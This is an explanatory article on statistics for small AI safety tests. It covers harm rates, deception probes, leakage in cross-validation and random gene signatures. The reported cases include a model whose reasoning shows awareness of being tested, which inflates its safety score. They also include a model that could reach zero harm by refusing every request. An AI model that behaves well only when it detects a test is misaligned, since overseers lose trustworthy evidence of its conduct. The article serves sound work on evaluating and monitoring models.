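# Null baselines and overfitting in small-sample tests of whether an AI model has become safer

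## What is claimed when a model is said to have become safer?

AI developers test new versions of a model for harmful behaviour before release, and they commonly report how each version compares with the one before it. Many of these tests have only a few dozen or a few hundred cases. In a sample that small, a safety score can improve by luck even if the model is no safer. It can also improve through *overfitting*, which means fitting or choosing a model or method so closely to particular cases that it scores higher on them than on new ones. One guard against both is a *null baseline*, which is the result the same procedure gives when the claimed effect is absent by construction.

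Most major model releases now come with a claim that the new model is safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Alignment here means, roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement over Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures. Evidence for such claims can come from a model's behaviour or from its internals, and the two kinds of evidence are prone to different errors.

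### Behavioural scores and internal signatures

A behavioural test gives the model a set of prompts or tasks and counts the bad outcomes. The usual summary is the *harm rate*, the share of trials in which the model gives a harmful response under a fixed scoring rule. Either a person or a second language model (an "LLM judge") can apply the rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn of every task, and ran an automated monitor over the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

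Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the tester provokes it, what counts as harm, which threat the tester has in mind and how many responses the tester samples. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI similarly warns readers against comparing scores across its system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change between them.

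The other kind of evidence comes from inside the model. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, its activations, and a researcher can record them. A *feature* is one measured quantity per case, such as the activation of one neuron on one prompt. A *signature* is a rule that combines several features into one number meant to indicate a property; a weighted sum of 500 activations that is supposed to rise when the model deceives would be one. Most signatures for language models are *probes*, simple classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train on activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detection, writes its baseline probe as

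P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists in finding the w and b that give high values on examples labelled deceptive and low values on examples labelled honest. A developer could then run the probe on a model before and after some change and report that the deception score fell.

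A safety claim based on a deception probe requires one more inference than a claim based on a harm rate. A behavioural test counts harmful responses, whereas the probe measures a pattern that accompanied deception in its training examples and may not accompany it elsewhere. Developers seem aware of the difference. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared the model's rate of misaligned behaviour with its predecessor's and used methods that examine internals as tools for investigating behaviour.

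### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a developer changes a chat model to make it safer. The developer gives the old and new versions the same 40 prompts, collects one response per prompt from each, and scores all the responses by the same rule. The old version gives 10 harmful responses and the new one gives 4.

| | Safe after the change | Harmful after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
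| Harmful before the change | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe before the change | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The harm rate fell from 25% to 10%, so a press release could truthfully announce 60% fewer harmful responses. The table also shows that eight of the 40 prompts went from harmful to safe, two went from safe to harmful, and the verdict on the other 30 did not change.

A *case* is one unit used for testing or fitting; here each prompt is a case. The choice of unit affects what a reported rate measures. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The published figures therefore give a rate per prompt, even though chatbot users receive individual responses.

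The *tuning set* consists of the cases whose results a developer uses to train, adjust or choose between versions. If the developer in the example had tried five variants of the change on the 40 prompts and kept the best, those prompts would be a tuning set. A *held-out set* consists of cases that played no part in training, adjusting or choosing, such as 40 new prompts that nobody ran until the final version was fixed. An overfitted model scores better on the tuning set than on the held-out set. For example, a filter that blocked the exact wording of the 40 prompts would score perfectly on them and do nothing about any others. Developers often fail to keep the two sets separate in places that few people check. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that tools for building LLM judges seldom keep one set of examples for tuning the judge and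 another for checking it.

To get a null baseline, the developer could run the old version through the 40 prompts twice and count how many verdicts differ, since the model is the same in both runs. For a signature, the null baseline is a set of signatures built from randomly chosen features. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* made this comparison famous in cancer research.

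A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time, so somebody who suspected a bias towards heads and then saw nine could report a p-value of about 0.01. This is not the probability that the coin is fair. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a test in which 75 of 150 prompts draw out a harmful response, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the underlying success rate. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that many people overstate how certain they can be that the interval contains the true value. It also repeats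 the American Statistical Association's warning that a statistically significant effect need not be important.

### Four claims in one number

A reader told that a model gives "60% fewer harmful responses" may conclude any of four things, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

The most modest claim is that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so even an unchanged model does not always get the same verdict on the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under varying random seeds and settings, and found that a single response agreed with the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. At that rate, a test of 40 prompts would have about three wrong labels. The choice of prompts adds more random variation, because another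 40 would have given different counts. The observed change therefore needs to be compared with the spread of changes that arise when the model's safety has not changed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result of OpenAI's simulation. If Astra and Sol were equally prone to serious misbehaviour and the flags were independent, a split of 107 flags as lopsided as 34 to 73 would occur less than once in a thousand repetitions.

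A stronger claim is that the improvement holds on new cases. To support it, the developer has to compare the score on the prompts used during development with the score on a held-out set. It also matters how new the cases are. In one of OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, which makes the test harder than adding more prompts from a familiar attacker would. The coding simulation used tasks from OpenAI's own employees, so the company treats it more as a signal about internal use than as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

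A claim that a model has become safer also assumes that the number measures safety rather than something correlated with it. A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, so the developer in the example would have to test both versions on harmless prompts to see whether the new one simply refuses more. Psychologists call this issue construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The same issue arises with probes. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained linear probes for deception on six models and included two checks on whether the probes had picked up only correlated features. In OpenAI's simulation, test awareness was another possible explanation for Astra's better results. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6%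 of trajectories, against 2.8% for Sol, and a model that behaves well because it detects a test has not become safer in use. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This result addresses much of the concern, but it cannot exclude awareness that the model never expressed in its reasoning.

Finally, a reader may conclude that the developer's change caused the improvement. To support this conclusion, the test needs a comparison model that went through everything except the change, such as the old version given the same amount of additional training on neutral text and tested under the same conditions. Comparing two finished products rarely meets this requirement. Astra's developers altered many things, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers during later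 training, so the difference between 34 and 73 flags doesn't show which alteration was responsible. That may not matter to a customer choosing between the models, but it should matter to a laboratory that wants to apply the method again.

Social scientists have long used this division. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes it from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who distinguish statistical conclusion validity, external validity, construct validity and internal validity, which correspond in order to the four claims above. The guidelines concern experiments in which people work with or without AI, but the same distinctions apply to safety tests of models. Kaur names three requirements for a safety test: enough cases, test inputs that represent real use, and evidence that a pass reflects a lasting safety property and not a learned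 way of passing. The list omits causation, which is reasonable because a model's fitness for release does not depend on what made it fit.

A low p-value for the 40 prompts would support the claim that the improvement was not due to chance. The result would extend to new cases only if the prompts were a random sample of the prompts that matter and nobody had tuned on them. It would not show whether the score measures safety. Even the check against chance is often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.

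### Why safety tests are often small

Beyer and colleagues found that the common sets of harmful prompts hold 100 to 500 each, and that researchers often use only part of a set, in one instance 40 prompts and in others 50 or 100. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 50 prompts and three small models, and reports the observed success rates without claiming statistical significance. Arawjo found virtually no guidance on which statistical methods suit evaluations with fewer than 100 cases.

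Money is part of the explanation, especially for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task over many steps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at $163, with single tasks costing from $0.08 to $32. On a related benchmark that includes images, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass of the most expensive model, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left one model out of a web-browsing benchmark because the run was expected to cost about $20,000. These benchmarks measure ability, but a safety test that lets an agent act over as many steps also has to pay for those steps. Attacks on ordinary chat models can also require a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues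 count 256,000 forward passes through the model for one widely used automated attack at its default settings.

Grading also takes time, particularly where only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one. An LLM judge removes the wait for human graders, but someone has to check its verdicts against human ones, and the human verdicts then become the small sample. In a demonstration by Arawjo, each model has 80 graded items, and the correction for the judge's errors depends on 25 human labels. Outside testers may also face a deadline. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before release.

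The last reason is that serious failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size records hardly any. The 73 flags against Sol amount to about one in 740 tasks. At that rate, a test of 40 tasks would record no serious failures about 95 times in 100, and a model with half the rate would usually produce the same result. Developers address this by collecting difficult cases. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models were handling badly. This yields enough failures to compare two models, but the error rates no longer estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

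## Why does a signature fitted on few cases look strong when there is nothing in it?

Small samples cause more trouble for internal signatures than for harm rates. A harm rate is a single count, whereas a signature can draw on thousands of features. With only a few dozen cases, some combination of those features will match almost any set of labels, even meaningless ones.

Suppose the developer in the running example also wants a probe for deception. The developer takes the new version's 40 transcripts, one per prompt, and records 4,096 activations for each. A contractor then labels 20 transcripts "deceptive" and 20 "honest" at random. No probe can predict such labels on new transcripts better than chance, but a probe can still appear very accurate on these 40.

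### Any labelling of 40 transcripts has a perfect fit

Each transcript is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A linear rule cuts that space with a flat boundary, a hyperplane, and assigns the points on either side to different classes. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate without error in d dimensions:

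C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

Here "(n−1 choose k)" is the number of ways to pick k items from n−1. The result requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. It is usually dated to 1965, when Cover published it in a journal, though he credits several earlier authors with proofs.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. The proof starts with a labelling of n points that some hyperplane separates, then adds a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) labellings count twice. Hence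 C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

For three points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. In three dimensions it gives all 8. Whenever n is at most d, the sum includes every k from 0 to n−1, so its terms add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the count is 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. Algebra leads to the same conclusion, because finding weights that give +1 on each "deceptive" transcript and −1 on each "honest" one means solving 40 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the 40 lists of activations are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions.

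The 40 transcripts have about 1.1 trillion possible labellings, and a linear probe on 4,096 features can reproduce any of them perfectly, including the contractor's. Forty features would be enough. With 20, the probe can still reproduce exactly half of all labellings, and with ten fixed in advance, about one in 1,900. But a developer who can pick the ten from 4,096 has more than 10²⁹ sets to choose from, so using few features doesn't prevent overfitting if the developer searched many sets to find them. Simon makes the same point about gene expression in *Myths about the Development and Validation of Predictive Classifiers*: when features far outnumber cases, some set of features and weights always gives zero error on the training data.

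Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two error-free rules can put it in different classes. When n is at most d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. The 40 labels therefore don't constrain how an error-free probe will classify the 41st transcript.

### The best of 4,096 noise features

A more cautious developer might distrust a probe with thousands of weights and look for a single neuron that tracks the labels. The usual measure of how closely it tracks them is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1. A noise feature has a true correlation of zero, but in a sample of 40 its observed correlation is typically about 0.16 above or below zero.

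The largest of many such correlations will be much further out. If a feature is normally distributed and unrelated to the labels, then

t = r × √(n−2) / √(1−r²)

follows a t-distribution with n−2 degrees of freedom, here 38. From this distribution, the probability that one noise feature reaches a correlation of at least 0.55 in either direction is about 0.00024. Multiplied by 4,096 features, that comes to roughly one. So the developer should expect to find about one neuron with a correlation of 0.55 or more when there is nothing to find. The largest correlation has a median of 0.56 and lies between 0.51 and 0.63 in 90% of repetitions.

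If the developer reported only that neuron, the p-value would be about 0.0002. Its AUROC on these 40 transcripts would be about 0.82, compared with 0.5 for chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "deceptive" transcript scores above a randomly chosen "honest" one.

The same calculation gives the correlation that about one noise feature will reach for other sample sizes:

| Cases | 100 features | 4,096 features | 40,960 features |
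|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The shortage of cases is the main problem, because ten times as many features raise the figure only slightly, while ten times as many cases cut it to about a third.

Combining the best features makes the signature look even stronger. Of the 4,096 noise features, the ten strongest will have correlations with the labels of roughly 0.47 to 0.55, ignoring sign. If the developer flips signs so that all ten correlate positively and then averages them, their chance agreement with the labels adds up while the rest of their variation partly cancels. The average correlates with the labels at about 0.87, enough to classify nearly all 40 transcripts correctly.

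*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found voxels in a dead salmon that appeared to respond to pictures of people. The paper gives a similar demonstration using a real language-model architecture, BERT, with random, untrained weights, so the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and correlated summary components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 cases and 4,096 features, a correlation would have to reach about 0.63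 to pass.

The calculation so far treats the features as independent, but in real activations many neurons rise and fall together, so the effective number of tries is smaller than the number of features. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 4,096 features consist of 100 groups of near-identical copies. The developer then has about 100 tries, and the largest chance correlation will typically be around 0.40. It also varies more than it would if the features were independent, with a 90% range of 0.35 to 0.52.

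Correlation has a larger effect on the number of features that look significant. About 205 of 4,096 noise features will have p < 0.05 whether or not they are correlated, because each has a 5% chance. With independent features, the standard deviation of that count is 14, so 350 "significant" neurons would be overwhelming evidence that something is going on. With the 100 groups the standard deviation is 89, and a count of 350 is unremarkable. (Correlated features also allow randomly chosen signatures to pick up a real signal, which is a separate problem.)

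The developer will rarely know the effective number of tries, but a *permutation test* doesn't require it. The developer shuffles the labels, leaves the activations unchanged, reruns the whole analysis and records the best result, then repeats this procedure many times. Because the activations keep their correlations, the recorded results show how strong a signature can look by chance with these particular features.

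### Choosing features before cross-validating

With only 40 cases, few researchers want to hold out half of them for testing, so they use *cross-validation*. They divide the cases into parts called folds, fit the rule on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been tested once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single case.

Cross-validation often goes wrong when the developer chooses features before setting any transcripts aside. For example, the developer might rank all 4,096 features by their correlation with the labels across all 40 transcripts and keep the best ten. The developer then sets one transcript aside, fits weights for the ten features on the other 39, and predicts the missing label. The weights were fitted without that transcript, but its label had already helped to choose the features. A noise feature made the list partly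 because its value on that transcript happened to fit the label, so it will tend to predict that transcript correctly. This is a form of *leakage*, which means any route by which information about the held-out cases reaches the fitting or the choice of features.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the effect on two well-known cancer data sets. One had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal, with expression measured for 2,000 genes. The other had 72 samples from two types of leukaemia, with 7,129 genes. They built a linear rule by adding one gene at a time. When they chose the genes using all samples and cross-validated within that search, three genes gave an error of 6.5% on the colon data and 0% on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the choice of genes inside every round of cross-validation,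 the errors were around 15% and 5%.

They also compared cross-validation with a true test set, using a second method that starts from all genes and repeatedly discards the least useful. They split the colon tissues in half 50 times, each time doing all the gene selection and fitting on one half and testing on the other. The average test error was never below 17.5%, whatever the number of genes. Cross-validation that included the gene selection gave an error estimate close to this figure.

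Both data sets contain a real difference between the classes, which leakage only exaggerated. To see what leakage does alone, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels of the colon tissues 20 times. The leaky cross-validation then gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with only eight. The correct procedure gave 40% to 45%, about the same as guessing "tumour" and "normal" in the proportions of the sample. Running the whole analysis on shuffled labels provides a null baseline, which reveals the leak before anyone finds the faulty step.

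Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, did the same with simulated data, as Simon (2003) summarises in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*. They generated 20 profiles of 6,000 genes each from one distribution and arbitrarily labelled ten as class 1 and ten as class 2. An unbiased estimate should therefore centre on 10 errors out of 20.

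| Procedure | Errors among 20 profiles |
|---|---|
| No cross-validation | 0 in 98.2% of data sets, never more than 1 |
| Genes chosen on all 20 profiles, then cross-validation | 0 in 90.2% of data sets |
| Genes chosen again in each round of cross-validation | Median 11, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating after the selection was hardly better than not cross-validating at all. Simon gives the published example of a gene-expression rule that predicted whether breast cancer would spread within five years. The improper procedure misclassified 12 of the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, and the proper procedure misclassified 18. The investigators calculated both figures but put the second in supplementary material on a website.

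Setting test samples aside at random doesn't help either if they have already been used to choose the genes. Ambroise and McLachlan describe earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who chose three genes using all the leukaemia samples, then split the samples into training and test sets 200 times and found an average test error of 0%. This selection bias persisted despite warnings. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, published in 2006, found it in the results of a fairly large number of publications.

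For the 40 transcripts, the correct order is:

1. Set one transcript aside, together with its label.
2. Rank the 4,096 features on the other 39 transcripts and keep the best ten.
3. Fit the weights and the cut-off on the same 39.
4. Predict the label of the transcript that was set aside.
5. Return to the first step with the next transcript, and discard everything from the previous round.

The 40 rounds will generally produce different lists of ten features. As Simon explains, the resulting error rate describes the procedure rather than any particular list. To get the signature for later use, the developer runs the procedure once more on all 40 transcripts. If the developer also chooses the layer or the number of features by looking at results, those choices should be made within each round too, which can be done with a second cross-validation nested inside the first.

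### How uncertain a cross-validated score is

Correct cross-validation removes the bias, but its estimates still vary a lot. In the simulation with 20 random profiles, it gave anywhere from 0 to 20 errors. The number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses would almost never vary so widely. The error counts vary more because the rounds of leave-one-out cross-validation share nearly all their training cases, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. An unlucky researcher could therefore follow the correct procedure on pure noise and still find a signature that looks very accurate.

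Another simulation in Simon's slides has 40 cases, with ten genes chosen from 5,000 and this time a real signal. The signature's true error was 7.8%. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimated this at 9.2% on average, but with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Splitting the cases in half gave an average estimate of 34.5%, because a rule developed on 20 cases is much worse than one developed on 40.

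Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, studied this variation in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on scans to predict a diagnosis or what a person is looking at. He simulated two classes that a linear classifier could tell apart with 75% accuracy, then compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. Based on these simulations and results from real scans, he advises readers to expect errors of about ±15 percentage points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. One estimate in ten will be further off. Interpolation gives about ±13 points for 40 cases, so a probe with a cross-validated accuracy of 75% could plausibly have a true accuracy of 62%.

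Researchers often use the spread of scores across folds to calculate an error bar. Varoquaux compared such error bars with the errors that actually occurred in his simulation, once for leave-one-out and once for 50 random splits that each tested on 20% of the cases:

| Cases | Leave-one-out: calculated | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 splits: calculated | 50 splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
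| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

With 50 splits, the calculated error bar was only about a quarter as wide as it should have been, because the formula treats the splits as 50 independent experiments when they reuse the same few cases. A report that a probe reached "75% ± 3%" over many random splits of 30 transcripts may well contain this mistake.

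Better cross-validation can't reduce the uncertainty much. Varoquaux repeated the experiment with an ideal classifier, built from the known distributions rather than learned from the sample, and the accuracy estimates varied about as much. Most of the error comes from having few cases to test on. Even 100 independent tests of a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% would leave an uncertainty of ±7 points, and cases that resemble one another give less information than independent ones.

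When scores are uncertain, trying several methods also makes a high score by chance more likely. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person who was looking at faces or places and swapped the two labels in every second session, so that the scans should not have predicted the labels. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies lay between 44% and 52%. The best variant reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four, so a researcher who had only four sessions and published only the best variant would have had a convincing result from meaningless labels.

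Something like this may have happened across the brain-imaging literature. Varoquaux gathered sample sizes from 642 studies (the median was 89) and found that reported accuracy often fell as samples grew. This would be expected if small studies produce scattered results and journals favour the high ones. Varoquaux also considers another explanation, that larger studies tend to mix more varied patients and scanners, which could make prediction harder, but notes that prediction improved in one autism study after data from several sites were pooled.

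### Perfect fits that generalise

A probe with more features than cases and a perfect training score can still predict well on new cases. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still work well on new data, and the theory of *benign overfitting* explains how a linear rule can do the same. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, linear regression can fit every noisy training example exactly and predict nearly as well as the best possible linear rule.

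The result concerns the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a few directions in the data vary strongly and carry the signal, while a very large number of others vary only weakly. The fitted rule can then learn the signal from the strong directions and fit the random errors in the labels by spreading them thinly over the weak ones. Each weak direction contributes so little to the prediction for a new case that the fitted errors do almost no harm. Having more features can therefore help, because the weak directions must greatly outnumber the training cases.

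This is compatible with Cover's count. Cover considered every rule that fits the training cases, and some of those rules will put a new case on one side of the boundary while others put it on the other. A training algorithm produces only one of these rules, and its tendency toward small weights may suit the data. Cover also set aside the facts that, in real problems, cases of one class tend to cluster together and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes.

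Whether such a preference helps depends on whether the labels are related to the features, and you can't tell that from the training score. Simon's simulations typically produced near-perfect training scores with or without a real signal. In the 40-case simulation with a real signal, the average training error was 0.7% and the true error was 7.8%. In the simulation with 20 random profiles, the training error was zero in 98.2% of data sets and the true error was 50%. The developer with 40 transcripts and 4,096 activations was guaranteed a perfect fit whatever the labels were, so that fit isn't evidence for or against the probe.

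## Why did random gene sets predict cancer outcome as well as many published signatures?

In breast cancer studies, signatures made of randomly chosen genes predicted how long patients would live, and they did so in more than one group of patients. The random genes carried a real signal, which they shared with thousands of other genes. This problem is harder to detect than overfitting, which a held-out set will usually reveal because a signature fitted to noise fails on new cases.

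The finding undermined a common argument. Researchers would study a process in cells or animals, such as wound healing or lack of oxygen, and list the genes whose expression (roughly, how active a gene is) changed with it. They would then show that patients whose tumours had the same pattern died sooner, and conclude that the process matters in human breast cancer. David Venet, Jacques Dumont and Vincent Detours examined that last step in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They compare the link between a signature and survival to the link between television sets per household and life expectancy across countries. Both television ownership and life expectancy rise with national wealth, but the television sets don't improve health.

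### Laughter, defeated mice and random genes

Venet and colleagues used a public data set of 295 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute (NKI), 79 of whom died during follow-up. They turned each signature into a split of the patients and tested it as follows:

1. Take the expression of the signature's genes in each patient's tumour.
2. Compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of those genes that varies most from patient to patient.
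3. Split the patients at the median of that sum.
4. Compare the survival of the two groups with Cox regression, a standard method that gives a p-value and a hazard ratio (the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other).

The survival data enter only at the last step, so the weights can't overfit the outcome the way a trained probe's weights can.

"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" begins with three signatures that had no plausible connection with cancer. One recorded how laughter after a meal changes gene expression in blood cells, another recorded where on the body skin cells were located, and the third came from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat. All three were significantly associated with survival.

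Three examples might be flukes, so Venet and colleagues also tested a public collection of 1,890 signatures from across biomedicine. Of these, 67% were associated with survival at p < 0.05 and 23% at p < 0.00001. When they replaced each signature with the same number of randomly chosen genes, the figures rose to 77% and 30%.

For the main comparison, they collected 47 published breast cancer signatures and set each against 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Forty-two of the 47 did predict survival. But 11 did worse than the median random signature, and 28 were not significantly better than random, meaning that they fell short of the best 5% of random signatures. (The results section counts 18 that passed, which leaves one signature unaccounted for. Nineteen would fit the reported 40%.)

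Larger signatures were more likely to be associated with survival, whatever genes they contained. About 26% of single genes were associated with survival at p < 0.05, compared with more than 90% of random signatures of over 100 genes. At the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 random signatures were significant.

The published signatures did better than the paper's title suggests. If none of the 47 had been better than random, only two or three should have reached the top 5%, and about half should have fallen below the median. As a group, then, they predicted outcome better than random genes, though the comparison doesn't show why.

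The pattern also held in a second group of patients and for a second outcome, survival without relapse, though less strongly:

| | NKI, overall survival | NKI, relapse-free survival | Second group, overall survival | Second group, relapse-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an event | 79 of 295 | 101 of 295 | 96 of 380 | 139 of 393 |
| Signatures in the public collection with p < 0.05 | 67% | 56% | 52% | 45% |
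| Published breast cancer signatures in the top 5% of random ones | 40% | 35% | 29% | 31% |

### One factor behind thousands of genes

Tumours differ in how fast their cells divide, and patients with fast-dividing tumours tend to die sooner. Doctors had for decades used this rate, called proliferation, to predict outcome. Dividing cells express thousands of specific genes. *Prognostic signatures in breast cancer* (Ng, Weigelt and colleagues, 2012) explains that virtually any large collection of genes will therefore contain many related to proliferation.

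A short calculation shows why a random collection can measure such a factor well even if each gene measures it badly. Suppose every feature mixes one shared factor f with noise of its own:

xᵢ = √r × f + √(1−r) × eᵢ

Here f and each eᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two features then correlate at r, and each one correlates with the factor at √r. If you average k features, the shared part stays at √r × f while the variance of the noise shrinks to (1−r)/k. The average has a total variance of r + (1−r)/k, so its correlation with the factor is

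√( kr / (1 + (k−1)r) )

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to calculate how reliable a test becomes with more questions.

For r = 0.1, a weak correlation, the formula gives the second column below. The other two columns also assume, for illustration, that the factor correlates with outcome at 0.3 and that the features carry no other information about outcome.

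| Features averaged | Correlation with the factor | Correlation with outcome | Chance of p < 0.05 with 295 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 99.9% |

The model is crude, but it reproduces the effect of size. It also shows that adding cases makes random signatures more significant when there is a shared factor, whereas with pure noise it shrinks the chance correlations. With 2,950 patients, even the single feature would pass almost every time.

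Some genes become more active as proliferation increases and others become less active, so their signals would partly cancel in a plain average. The first principal component avoids this by giving the two groups weights of opposite sign.

To test the explanation, Venet and colleagues needed a measure of proliferation that didn't depend on cancer outcomes. They started with PCNA, a protein that helps regulate DNA copying and that laboratories often use to gauge how many cells are dividing. They picked the 1% of genes (131 of 13,077) whose expression correlated most positively with that of PCNA across 36 normal tissues from healthy people, and called the median expression of these genes the meta-PCNA index. They then used linear regression to remove the variation associated with the index from each gene's expression in the tumour data, leaving the gene's mean unchanged.

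After this adjustment, the associations with survival almost disappeared for both published and random signatures, although a few published ones stayed strongly associated. Any processing that damages data will weaken associations, so the researchers repeated the adjustment with the index values shuffled among patients. The associations survived, which suggests that the real index had removed something specific. Before adjustment, a signature's correlation with the index accounted for about 90% of the variation in hazard ratios among the published signatures. Many of the signatures that beat the random ones may therefore have simply measured proliferation more accurately.

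Some earlier researchers tried to rule out proliferation as the explanation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. This fails because 58% of all the genes measured in the NKI patients correlated with the proliferation index. When Venet and colleagues deleted the cell-cycle genes from a stem-cell signature, the remaining genes still correlated with the index far more than genes in general did.

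The adjustment can't show that proliferation causes the deaths, and Venet and colleagues stress that they don't claim it does. Subtracting the index removes whatever varies with it, including both processes that harm patients by speeding up cell division and genes that merely correlate with the index. Proliferation also isn't the only predictor of outcome, since immune genes carry separate information in some types of breast tumour.

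### When random signatures win

Defenders of individual signatures raised objections. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* points out that the three unrelated signatures had fairly low hazard ratios (2.4, 1.9 and 1.8), that the method accepted an association in either direction, and that the three were tested on only one group of patients. Even if a direction were required in advance, random signatures would still pass more often than expected by chance, because the requirement would roughly halve both the share that pass and the 5% expected to pass by chance.

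The demand to test signatures in more groups of patients is more convincing. Wong (2019), in *From bewilderment to enlightenment in cancer research… hopefully*, puts the chance that a random signature is significant in any one breast cancer data set at about 50%. If seven data sets were independent, only one random signature in 128 would be significant in all of them. Wong found that the actual distribution departed from this prediction, and warns that some "independent" data sets are less independent than they seem. The results are also unlikely to be independent because proliferation is a shared factor, and genes that track it in one group of patients will tend to track it in the next.

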